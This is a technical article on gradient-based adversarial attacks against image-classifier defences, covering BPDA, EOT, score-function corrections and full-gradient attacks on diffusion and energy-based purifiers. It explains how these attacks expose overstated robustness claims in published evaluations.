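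An exact gradient that has shrunk to almost nothing can be less useful to an attacker than a biased one. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. The loop is differentiable, but the gradient vanishes as it passes back through the steps. Replacing the loop with the identity on the backward pass made accuracy under attack drop significantly.

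### Smooth replacements in both directions

The attacker can also replace the awkward step on the forward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues did this for the rounding in JPEG compression and in colour reduction, using a function from Shin and Song (2017):

r(x) = [x] + (x − [x])³

Here [x] is x rounded to the nearest whole number. At x = 2.4, true rounding gives 2 with a slope of 0, while the replacement gives 2.064 with a slope of 0.48. The replacement still jumps from 2.125 to 2.875 at x = 2.5. Its slope averages 0.25, while true rounding rises by 1 per unit overall, but the slope is never negative, so it doesn't reverse the gradient's direction.

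If the attacker uses the same function in the forward and backward passes, the gradient is correct for that function, apart from any jumps. But the objective is then wrong, because the attacker is attacking a modified defence. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by making the smooth version part of the defence they tested. They recommend that designers of such defences use only differentiable changes, so that evaluators can rely on exact gradients. An evaluator who smooths somebody else's defence must still score the finished images on the original defence.

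Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step on both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. The encoding example suggests why. The ramps turn 0.66 into 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, while the true encoding is six ones and four zeros. The classifier was never trained on such fractions, so its gradient there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real encodings. With BPDA, the classifier receives the true encoding, and only the path from the encoding back to the pixel is approximate.

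The cubic function avoids most of this mismatch because it stays within 0.125 of the rounded value. Replacing the defence in both the forward and backward passes therefore works best when the replacement's output is close to the true defence's. BPDA can also work with a replacement whose output is quite different, as long as its slope points the right way.

### Random choices that depend on the image

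EOT can have a bias even when every single-draw gradient is exact. If the image affects the probability of each draw, the average of the gradients leaves out part of the gradient of the average. Write p(θ | x) for the probability of draw θ on image x. The average loss is the sum of p(θ | x)·L(x, θ) over all draws, and the product rule gives

∇E[L] = E[∇L] + E[L · ∇log p(θ | x)]

The second term uses the identity ∇p = p·∇log p. It is called the score-function term because statisticians call ∇log p the score function. EOT estimates only the first term.

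If a defence gives a loss of 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, the average loss is x and its slope is 1, but each draw has a slope of 0. EOT averages the slopes of the draws, so it returns 0 for any number of draws. The score-function term is 1/x when the loss is 1 and 0 when the loss is 0, so it averages to x · 1/x = 1, the correct slope.

The correction can be very noisy. In this example its variance is 1/x − 1, which is 1 at x = 0.5 but 99 at x = 0.01. Mohamed and colleagues recommend subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss before multiplying. This keeps the estimate unbiased because ∇log p averages to zero. With a baseline of 1 − x, both outcomes in the example give 1, so the variance is zero. An attacker wouldn't normally know the best baseline, but the mean loss of the other draws in the same step is easy to use and also avoids bias.

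Leaving out the score-function term adds a fixed b² to the squared error, while including it adds variance V per draw, or V/n after averaging n draws. If we ignore any correlation with the first term, including the score-function term reduces the error when n exceeds V/b². With V = 99 and b = 0.3, this takes more than 1,100 draws per step. Mohamed and colleagues also show that variance tends to grow with the number of random variables, which is a problem when attacking a defence that makes thousands of random choices per image.

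Stochastic activation pruning is such a defence. Athalye and colleagues defeated it without the score-function term, although their result doesn't show how large that term was.

The correction fails if the image determines which draws are possible. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. Its average is θ/2, which has a slope of 1/2 with respect to θ, but the score-function formula gives −1/2. Increasing θ makes larger numbers possible, and the formula leaves out their contribution because it uses only the numbers that were already possible.

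Some image-dependent randomness needs no correction. If a defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s(x), the attacker can write the noise as s(x)·z, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. That distribution doesn't depend on the image, and backpropagation through s(x) accounts for the changing noise level. This works, for example, for the noise in Addepalli and colleagues' feature-smoothing defence. A choice between keeping and dropping an activation can't be rewritten this way without introducing a discontinuity.

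### Hard thresholds and smoothed losses

Jumps cause the same failure when the probabilities are fixed. Suppose the loss is 1 if x + θ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Raising x makes a loss of 1 more likely, but each draw has a slope of 0 except exactly at the threshold. An attacker without a good stand-in can add Gaussian noise δ of standard deviation σ to the image and estimate the slope of the smoothed loss from its values:

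∇E[L(x + δ)] = E[ (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) · δ ] / (2σ²)

This is the kind of gradient-free estimator that Salman and colleagues tried on smoothed classifiers, with paired noise to reduce the variance. It is a score-function gradient for noise the attacker adds, and it remains valid when the loss jumps. It estimates the gradient of the average loss around the image rather than the loss at the image itself, so wider noise smooths over more jumps but also blurs the loss's finer details.

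Tramèr and colleagues used smoothing to attack the k-winners-take-all defense. Along a random direction, the defended network's loss was roughly flat, then jumped to another level after a tiny change to the image. An ordinary 400-step PGD attack didn't reliably raise the loss and seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then averaged over 20,000 perturbed copies per step, using noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation limit. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The paper that introduced the defense had reported 13.1% and 50.0%.

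The paper describes its plan as estimating gradients from finite differences, but its printed formula averages the network's own gradients at x + δ and x − δ. The two methods can give estimates with opposite signs. For example, if the loss falls with a slope of −1 over each stretch of length 0.01 and jumps up by 0.03 at the end of each stretch, it rises overall by 2 per unit. Averaging gradients gives −1, because the jumps don't appear in any gradient, while finite differences over many stretches give about 2. The printed formula also divides by σ, which a finite-difference estimate requires and an average of gradients doesn't, so the formula may contain a mistake.

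Finite differences would explain the number of copies, if the attack did use them. For a linear loss on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, an estimate from N pairs of copies has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + 3,073/N) with the true gradient. This is 0.13 for 100 copies, 0.37 for 1,000 and 0.87 for 20,000. Averaging the network's gradients doesn't become less accurate in this way as the number of pixels grows, but the average would stay biased however many copies the attacker used.

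### Purification with an energy-based model

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, combined BPDA with EOT to test a purification defence. Their purifier uses an energy-based model, a network U that assigns lower values to more realistic images. It updates the image 1,500 times by the rule

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · zₖ

where τ is 0.01 and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the purified image. The defence averages the logits over 150 independent purifications.

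At each step, the attack purifies the image 15 times, averages the logits and computes the cross-entropy from that average. It then finds the gradient with respect to each purified image and applies the average of the 15 gradients to the original image, as the identity stand-in requires. Hill and colleagues took 50 steps of 2/255 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and repeated the attack from five random starts. An image that survives every run requires 3,750 gradient computations, each preceded by 1,500 purification updates. Running the evaluation on the full CIFAR-10 test set took about two and a half days on four graphics cards.

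To guard against chance errors, they also reclassified an image using 150 new purifications whenever the average of 15 gave a wrong label, and counted a success only if the label was still wrong. Some images had changed label between sets of about 10 purifications but were consistently classified correctly with about 150. The check adds little computation because it runs only when an attack appears to have succeeded.

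The defence classified 84.12% of unaltered images correctly and 54.90% under this combined attack. Its accuracy was 78.91% under an attack on the classifier that ignored the purifier. The combined attack's strength levelled off at 20 to 30 draws per step, which Hill and colleagues took as evidence that 15 draws came close to the strongest attack of this type.

That is a reasonable reading of the variance, but a biased gradient's error floor would also cause levelling off. The identity is a doubtful approximation here because it assumes that a change to the original image passes through the purifier at full strength. The defence is supposed to work by gradually erasing such changes over a long series of noisy updates. If it does, the true derivative is far from 1.

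The same problem affects their test of longer purification. Robustness was close to zero with up to 100 updates and rose until about 2,000. Longer purification may have removed more of the perturbation, but it may also have made the identity gradient less accurate, and an attack that uses only this gradient can't separate the two effects. Du and colleagues later found substantial vulnerabilities in energy-based purifiers by following the full gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* also found that direct gradients produced stronger attacks than BPDA on the purifiers it tested.

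Evaluators still use similar settings. *TARO* (2026), which presents a diffusion-based purifier, reports a BPDA and EOT attack with 50 steps and 15 draws per step. These settings may not suit a different purifier, because the useful number of draws depends on the ratio of σ² to b², and both vary between defences.

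## Gradients through long random purifiers

The identity function may also be a poor approximation of purifiers based on diffusion models, which rebuild the image over dozens or hundreds of random steps. An attacker can instead backpropagate through those steps, but this takes far more memory and time.

### What the full gradient requires

A diffusion model contains a network that estimates the noise in an image. DiffPure uses one as follows:

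1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, up to a preset level.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise, and remove a small part of it.
3. Add a little fresh noise, and repeat from step 2 until the noise level reaches zero.
4. Classify the result.

The added noise masks the attacker's changes, but too much also destroys the features that identify the object. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show an image of a dog that the classifier labels a frog after purification at DiffPure's usual noise level of 100, but labels correctly at a level of 60.

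In the DDPM version of a diffusion model, each denoising step is

xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − cₜ · ε(xₜ, t) ) / √αₜ + σₜ · zₜ

Here ε is the network's noise estimate, zₜ is fresh Gaussian noise, and αₜ, cₜ and σₜ are constants for that step. For a given set of random numbers, every step is differentiable, so multiplying the derivatives of all the steps gives the full gradient.

Backpropagation needs the network's internal values from every step, and standard software keeps them all in memory until the backward pass. Du and colleagues measured the memory used by a version of the energy-based purifier from *Stochastic Security*. It grew in proportion to the number of steps, and a 16 GB graphics card ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. If 150 steps nearly filled the card, the purifier's full 1,500 steps would need about 160 GB for one CIFAR-10 image.

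Attacking these purifiers also takes a long time. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) found that DiffPure took 4.13 seconds to purify one ImageNet image in 100 steps on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. An attack of 50 steps with 20 draws each needs 1,000 purifications, which would take 69 minutes per image if run one at a time, not counting backward passes. A later purifier with 620 steps takes 47 seconds per image, so the same attack would take 13 hours.

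### Three ways around the memory limit

DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous process described by an equation for how the image changes at each instant. A numerical solver starts from the purified image and runs a related equation backwards to recover the earlier images and the gradient together. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps because the solver rebuilds the intermediate images instead of storing them.

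The adjoint gradient would be exact if the solver made no errors, but a purifier is hard to run backwards accurately. Suppose each of 100 steps shrinks the difference between two nearby images by 5%. The whole run then shrinks it to 0.6%, so the reverse run magnifies errors about 170 times. An error of 0.001 in the purified image becomes 0.17 by the time the solver gets back to the start.

The surrogate process uses the same diffusion model with fewer, larger denoising steps. The attacker can then use ordinary backpropagation, because memory use depends on the surrogate's small number of steps. The resulting gradient is exact for the surrogate but a biased estimate of the real purifier's gradient.

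Du and colleagues instead compute the full gradient by gradient checkpointing, a technique from network training. The forward run saves only the image and the random noise at each step. In the backward pass, the attack reloads the image saved before the last step, reruns that step with the saved noise, computes the step's derivative and discards the network's internal values. It then does the same for each earlier step, working back to the first.

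The graphics card therefore needs room for only one step at a time. The saved images and noise still accumulate, but they can be kept in main memory. A CIFAR-10 image and its noise take about 25 KB per step in 32-bit numbers, or 37 MB for 1,500 steps. The resulting gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about 10⁻⁶. Their variance comes only from the defence's own random draws. The remaining drawback is the extra time needed to run each step twice.

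Even this gradient can be incomplete if the image affects the number of steps. Sun and colleagues propose a purifier that chooses the noise level for each image, using a network that measures how unusual the image looks. If a small change to the image adds or removes a denoising step, the output jumps. Backpropagation through the steps that ran leaves out this effect.

### The surrogate attack and the full gradient

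Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the surrogate attack was more effective against DiffPure than the adjoint attack. DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adjoint gradients, while Lee and Kim measured 46.84% with the surrogate attack at their best step size. The two evaluations also used different step-size rules, so the gradient may not account for the whole difference.

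Du and colleagues later ran both attacks with 20 draws per step, alongside their own full-gradient attack. The table gives percent accuracy at a limit of 8/255, scored with 50 purifications per image.

| Gradient | No attack | Under attack | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 93.33 | 91.67 | 23 |
| Surrogate | 87.06 | 50.59 | 4 |
| Full, with checkpointing | 93.33 | 41.76 | 18 |

The adjoint attack took the longest and had almost no effect. The other two attacks were tested on 510 images. The paper says the adjoint attack was tested on 100, but the percentages fit a sample of 60, in which case the attack lowered the number of correct answers by one. This result strongly supports Lee and Kim's ranking of the two approximations.

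Attacking with the full gradient left accuracy 9 points lower than attacking with the surrogate. With 510 images, sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But accuracy without an attack was 6 points lower in the surrogate run, which Du and colleagues attribute to the surrogate's denoising steps. This suggests that they scored the images on the shortened purifier instead of the real one. If so, DiffPure's true accuracy under the surrogate attack could be higher or lower than the reported 50.59%.

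The same paper makes cleaner comparisons with BPDA. It tested both kinds of gradient on the same 510 images and three purifiers, with 20 draws per step.

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA with the identity | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
| DDPM | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based, smooth version | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

The identity gradient overstated robustness by more than 40 points in every row. More draws would be unlikely to close gaps this large.

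Full gradients also lowered the results on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255. DiffPure's original evaluation gave 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.39% with a wider network. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, using 50 steps of 20 draws. They tested only 100 images, so each of their figures has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The drop for the ResNet-50 is almost certainly real, but the drop for the wider network is less certain.

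### An exact gradient that carries no information

The energy-based purifier in the table differs slightly from the one Hill and colleagues evaluated. In one dimension, each of their updates has a derivative of 1 − (τ²/2)·U″, where U″ is the second derivative of the energy U. Their network used leaky ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, so its energy is piecewise linear too. U″ is therefore zero, and the derivative of each update exactly 1, almost everywhere.

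For that network, backpropagating through all 1,500 steps gives the same gradient as BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. The purifier's response comes from crossing the kinks between the pieces, where its update jumps, and the gradient of a single draw doesn't capture those jumps.

Du and colleagues trained a new energy network with smooth activations, which gives U″ a useful value. The fall from 49.80% to 6.08% is therefore good evidence about the smooth purifier, because both attacks were run on it. It is weaker evidence about the original purifier, which kept 53.5% in their re-evaluation. A more direct test of the original would use the smooth network in its place on the backward pass, then test the finished images on the original.

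### Why a biased gradient can win on a fixed budget

By Du and colleagues' timings, an attacker could run the surrogate attack four and a half times in the 18 minutes that the full-gradient attack takes. The attacker could also use the time to take 90 draws per step instead of 20. Suppose single draws have the same variance σ² under both methods, and the surrogate's gradient has a bias of b. Its squared error is then lower if

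b² + σ²/90 < σ²/20

which holds when b is below about 0.20σ. With ten times as much computation for both methods, b would have to be below 0.06σ. A larger budget therefore favours the full gradient.

Bias harms sign steps more when the slopes are small. In the earlier example, every pixel has a slope of 0.1, the noise is 1, and the surrogate adds b to half the slopes and subtracts it from the rest. An unbiased gradient from 20 draws achieves 34% of the possible rise in the loss. With 90 draws, the surrogate would achieve 66% if b were 0 and 47% if b were 0.10. If b were 0.15, it would achieve 31%, less than the unbiased gradient.

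A short surrogate may also give gradients with less variance per draw. The full gradient multiplies the derivatives of many random steps, so its variance can grow quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each step multiplies the gradient by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance, averaging 1. The product has a variance of 0.22 after five steps and about 50 after 100 steps. At 100 steps, a few unusually large draws dominate an average over 20 draws.

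The example shows how an exact derivative can give a poor estimate of the average gradient. DiffPure may not be this extreme, and Du and colleagues found that 20 draws were enough for a strong full-gradient attack.

Du and colleagues' results with their framework, MEFA, suggest that the surrogate misses weaknesses that the full gradient can find, but they don't overturn Lee and Kim's finding that the surrogate beats the adjoint method. Du and colleagues gave the full-gradient attack four and a half times as much running time as the surrogate, so it is unknown whether the surrogate would still be weaker at equal running time. A fair test would give the surrogate the extra time, tune both step sizes and score both sets of images on the real purifier.

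Smaller steps strengthened Lee and Kim's surrogate attack and might also strengthen Du and colleagues' full-gradient attack, which used steps of 2/255.

### Faulty gradients in earlier evaluations

The biases described so far are deliberate compromises, but attack code can also omit part of the gradient by mistake. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) re-examined diffusion purifiers. *TARO* cites it and Lee and Kim's work as evidence that evaluations can substantially overstate robustness if the attack fails to differentiate through the purifier or account for its randomness.

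*DiffBreak* also introduced an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes. In the *TARO* experiments, this attack reduced the accuracy of one version of DiffPure to 0.0%. Part of that drop may come from the different limit, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of correct gradients.

Checkpointing code can also contain errors, and Du and colleagues report finding and fixing some in existing implementations. One possible mistake is to draw new noise when rerunning a step. The rerun then starts from the saved image but produces a different next image than the forward run did, so the derivatives no longer come from a single purification and their product is not the gradient of the forward run. Saving and reusing the noise prevents this, and comparing the result with ordinary backpropagation on a short purifier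 can detect it.

### Why averaging cannot repair a detached purifier

Some purifiers optimise the image at prediction time. They start from the input z₀ and repeatedly lower a guidance loss G, which measures how unnatural the image looks:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇G(zₖ)

The derivative of this step is 1 − η·G″ in one dimension. With many pixels, G″ becomes a matrix of second derivatives that describes how changing one pixel alters the purifier's correction to every other pixel. An attack through the whole purifier must account for this matrix's effect at every step.

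*TARO* explains how easily an evaluation can lose the dependence of ∇G on the image. By default, PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, does not record this dependence when it computes ∇G. The purifier still works on the forward pass, but the backward pass treats each correction as a constant. The purifier's derivative then becomes 1, so the attack unintentionally uses the identity gradient. Setting PyTorch's create_graph option to true keeps the dependence.

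For example, suppose a purifier lowers the squared difference between two pixels until both equal their average, and the classifier's loss on the purified image (z₁, z₂) is z₁ − 0.2·z₂. For an input (x₁, x₂), the loss is 0.8 times the average of x₁ and x₂, so the true gradient is (0.4, 0.4). The detached backward pass gives (1, −0.2). The attacker therefore raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the average and the loss unchanged.

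If the purifier also added random noise to each pixel, the detached gradient would still be (1, −0.2) on every draw. Averaging a thousand draws would give the same useless step as a single draw. Measures of agreement between draws would look excellent because the gradient has no variance.

This mistake had a large effect on the measured robustness of CLIPure, a purifier that optimises the image using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. In the original evaluation, two versions of CLIPure reached 91.1% and 88.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. *TARO* restores the missing derivatives and reports 0.0% for both under AutoAttack.

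*TARO*'s main evaluation also uses an approximate gradient, which replaces the purifier's whole run with a single step. Against an attack of 20 steps, with 20 draws per step, the paper's basic two-scale purifier kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a separate AutoAttack evaluation that backpropagated through the complete optimisation, accuracy was 71.09%.

The second test used only 128 images, so its figure has a standard error of about 4 points, and the attack algorithm changed along with the gradient. Still, a 17-point drop makes the first result doubtful. The paper's stronger variant, which adds a model of adversarial noise, scored about the same in both tests (86.91% and then 87.50%). Since AutoAttack's step-size rule can work poorly against random defences, PGD with the complete gradient would be a useful test of both versions.

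The paper also tests its purifier without the deliberate detachment that treats the target of each update as fixed. Removing the detachment lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in the main test. But that test used PGD with 20 draws, the kind of attack for which the paper describes the one-step approximation, so it is a weaker check than the complete unrolling.

### How many draws and denoising steps helped

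In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of draws and the length of a surrogate purifier. They created adversarial images using a short DDIM purifier, then tested them on other purifiers without using those purifiers' gradients. All the purifiers fed the same ResNet-50 classifier. The attack took 40 steps of 1/255, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, on 500 ImageNet-style photographs.

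The first table gives success rates in percent for different numbers of draws, with three denoising steps in the surrogate. The mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood.

| Draws per step | Minutes per image | No purifier | Mean filter | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 69.0 | 86.6 | 67.4 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
| 10 | 21.4 | 89.2 | 95.4 | 84.8 | 67.4 |

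Going from one draw to five raised success on DiffPure by 14.6 points, and going from five to ten added 3.8. Per doubling of draws, the gain fell less sharply, from about 6 points to 3.8. More than ten draws might therefore raise success on DiffPure further, although success on the undefended classifier had nearly stopped rising.

The attack keeps the image with the highest measured loss, so some of the first gain may come from this selection rather than from better gradients.

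Ten draws took more than nine times as long as five because five fitted in memory together and ten did not. On a card with more memory, ten draws might have been a good use of time.

The second table varies the number of denoising steps, with five draws per attack step.

| Denoising steps | Minutes per image | No purifier | Mean filter | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 93.2 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
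| 2 | 2.0 | 81.8 | 94.0 | 80.2 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 91.0 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 64.0 |

Attack success on the three purifiers barely changed beyond three steps, and most of the gain on DiffPure came from the second step. Wang and colleagues chose three steps because five took more than four times as long for a small improvement. Their results don't show that a three-step gradient is as good as one through all of DiffPure's steps, because they tested no more than five steps and measured how well images transfer between purifiers, not the worst an attacker could do with DiffPure's own gradient.

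The same experiments compared the surrogate's gradient with the identity. Both attacks used the same short purifier, five draws and 40 steps. On DiffPure, the identity gradient succeeded on 15.8% of images and the surrogate's gradient on 63.6%. On the mean filter, the gap was much smaller, with 77.6% for the identity and 94.2% for the surrogate. Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that simple filters leave an image nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter its structure even without an attack.

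### Draw and step counts in current evaluations

The recent purifier evaluations in the next table differ tenfold in gradient computations per image, and most use 20 draws per step.

| Attack | Steps | Draws per step | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEFA on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| MEFA on ImageNet | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| One-step gradient on TARO | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| DiffBreak's attack on TARO | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
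| Transfer through a DDIM surrogate | 40 | 5 | 200 |

Du and colleagues give some support for their number of steps with a plot in which the loss on one image settles after about 20 steps. They fixed the attack at 20 draws and studied only how many purifications are needed for scoring, so their results don't show whether the gradient needs more draws. A classifier's average answer can be stable over 50 purifications while the average gradient is still mostly noise.

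*TARO* takes its 20 attack steps from the 2025 evaluation of AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers. That evaluation also used 20 draws for the attack. *TARO* uses 20 draws throughout so that it can compare defences with similar computation. This makes the comparison more even, but it doesn't show that 20 draws are enough for any purifier. *TARO* tested DiffBreak's attack on only 64 images because running the draws one after another took so long.

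Wang and colleagues' paper is the only one of these to test several numbers of attack draws, and they chose five based on both the attack's success and their graphics card's memory. The right number also depends on the purifier. Nguyen and colleagues add more noise in both directions of the diffusion process, and conjecture that this helps against attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If they are right, 20 draws could be enough for DiffPure but too few for their purifier.

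Nguyen and colleagues' design needs only 29 denoising steps and takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, about a quarter of DiffPure's time. They note that the shorter process allows full backpropagation during evaluation. An evaluator could use the saved time to check whether independent averages of 20 draws agree.
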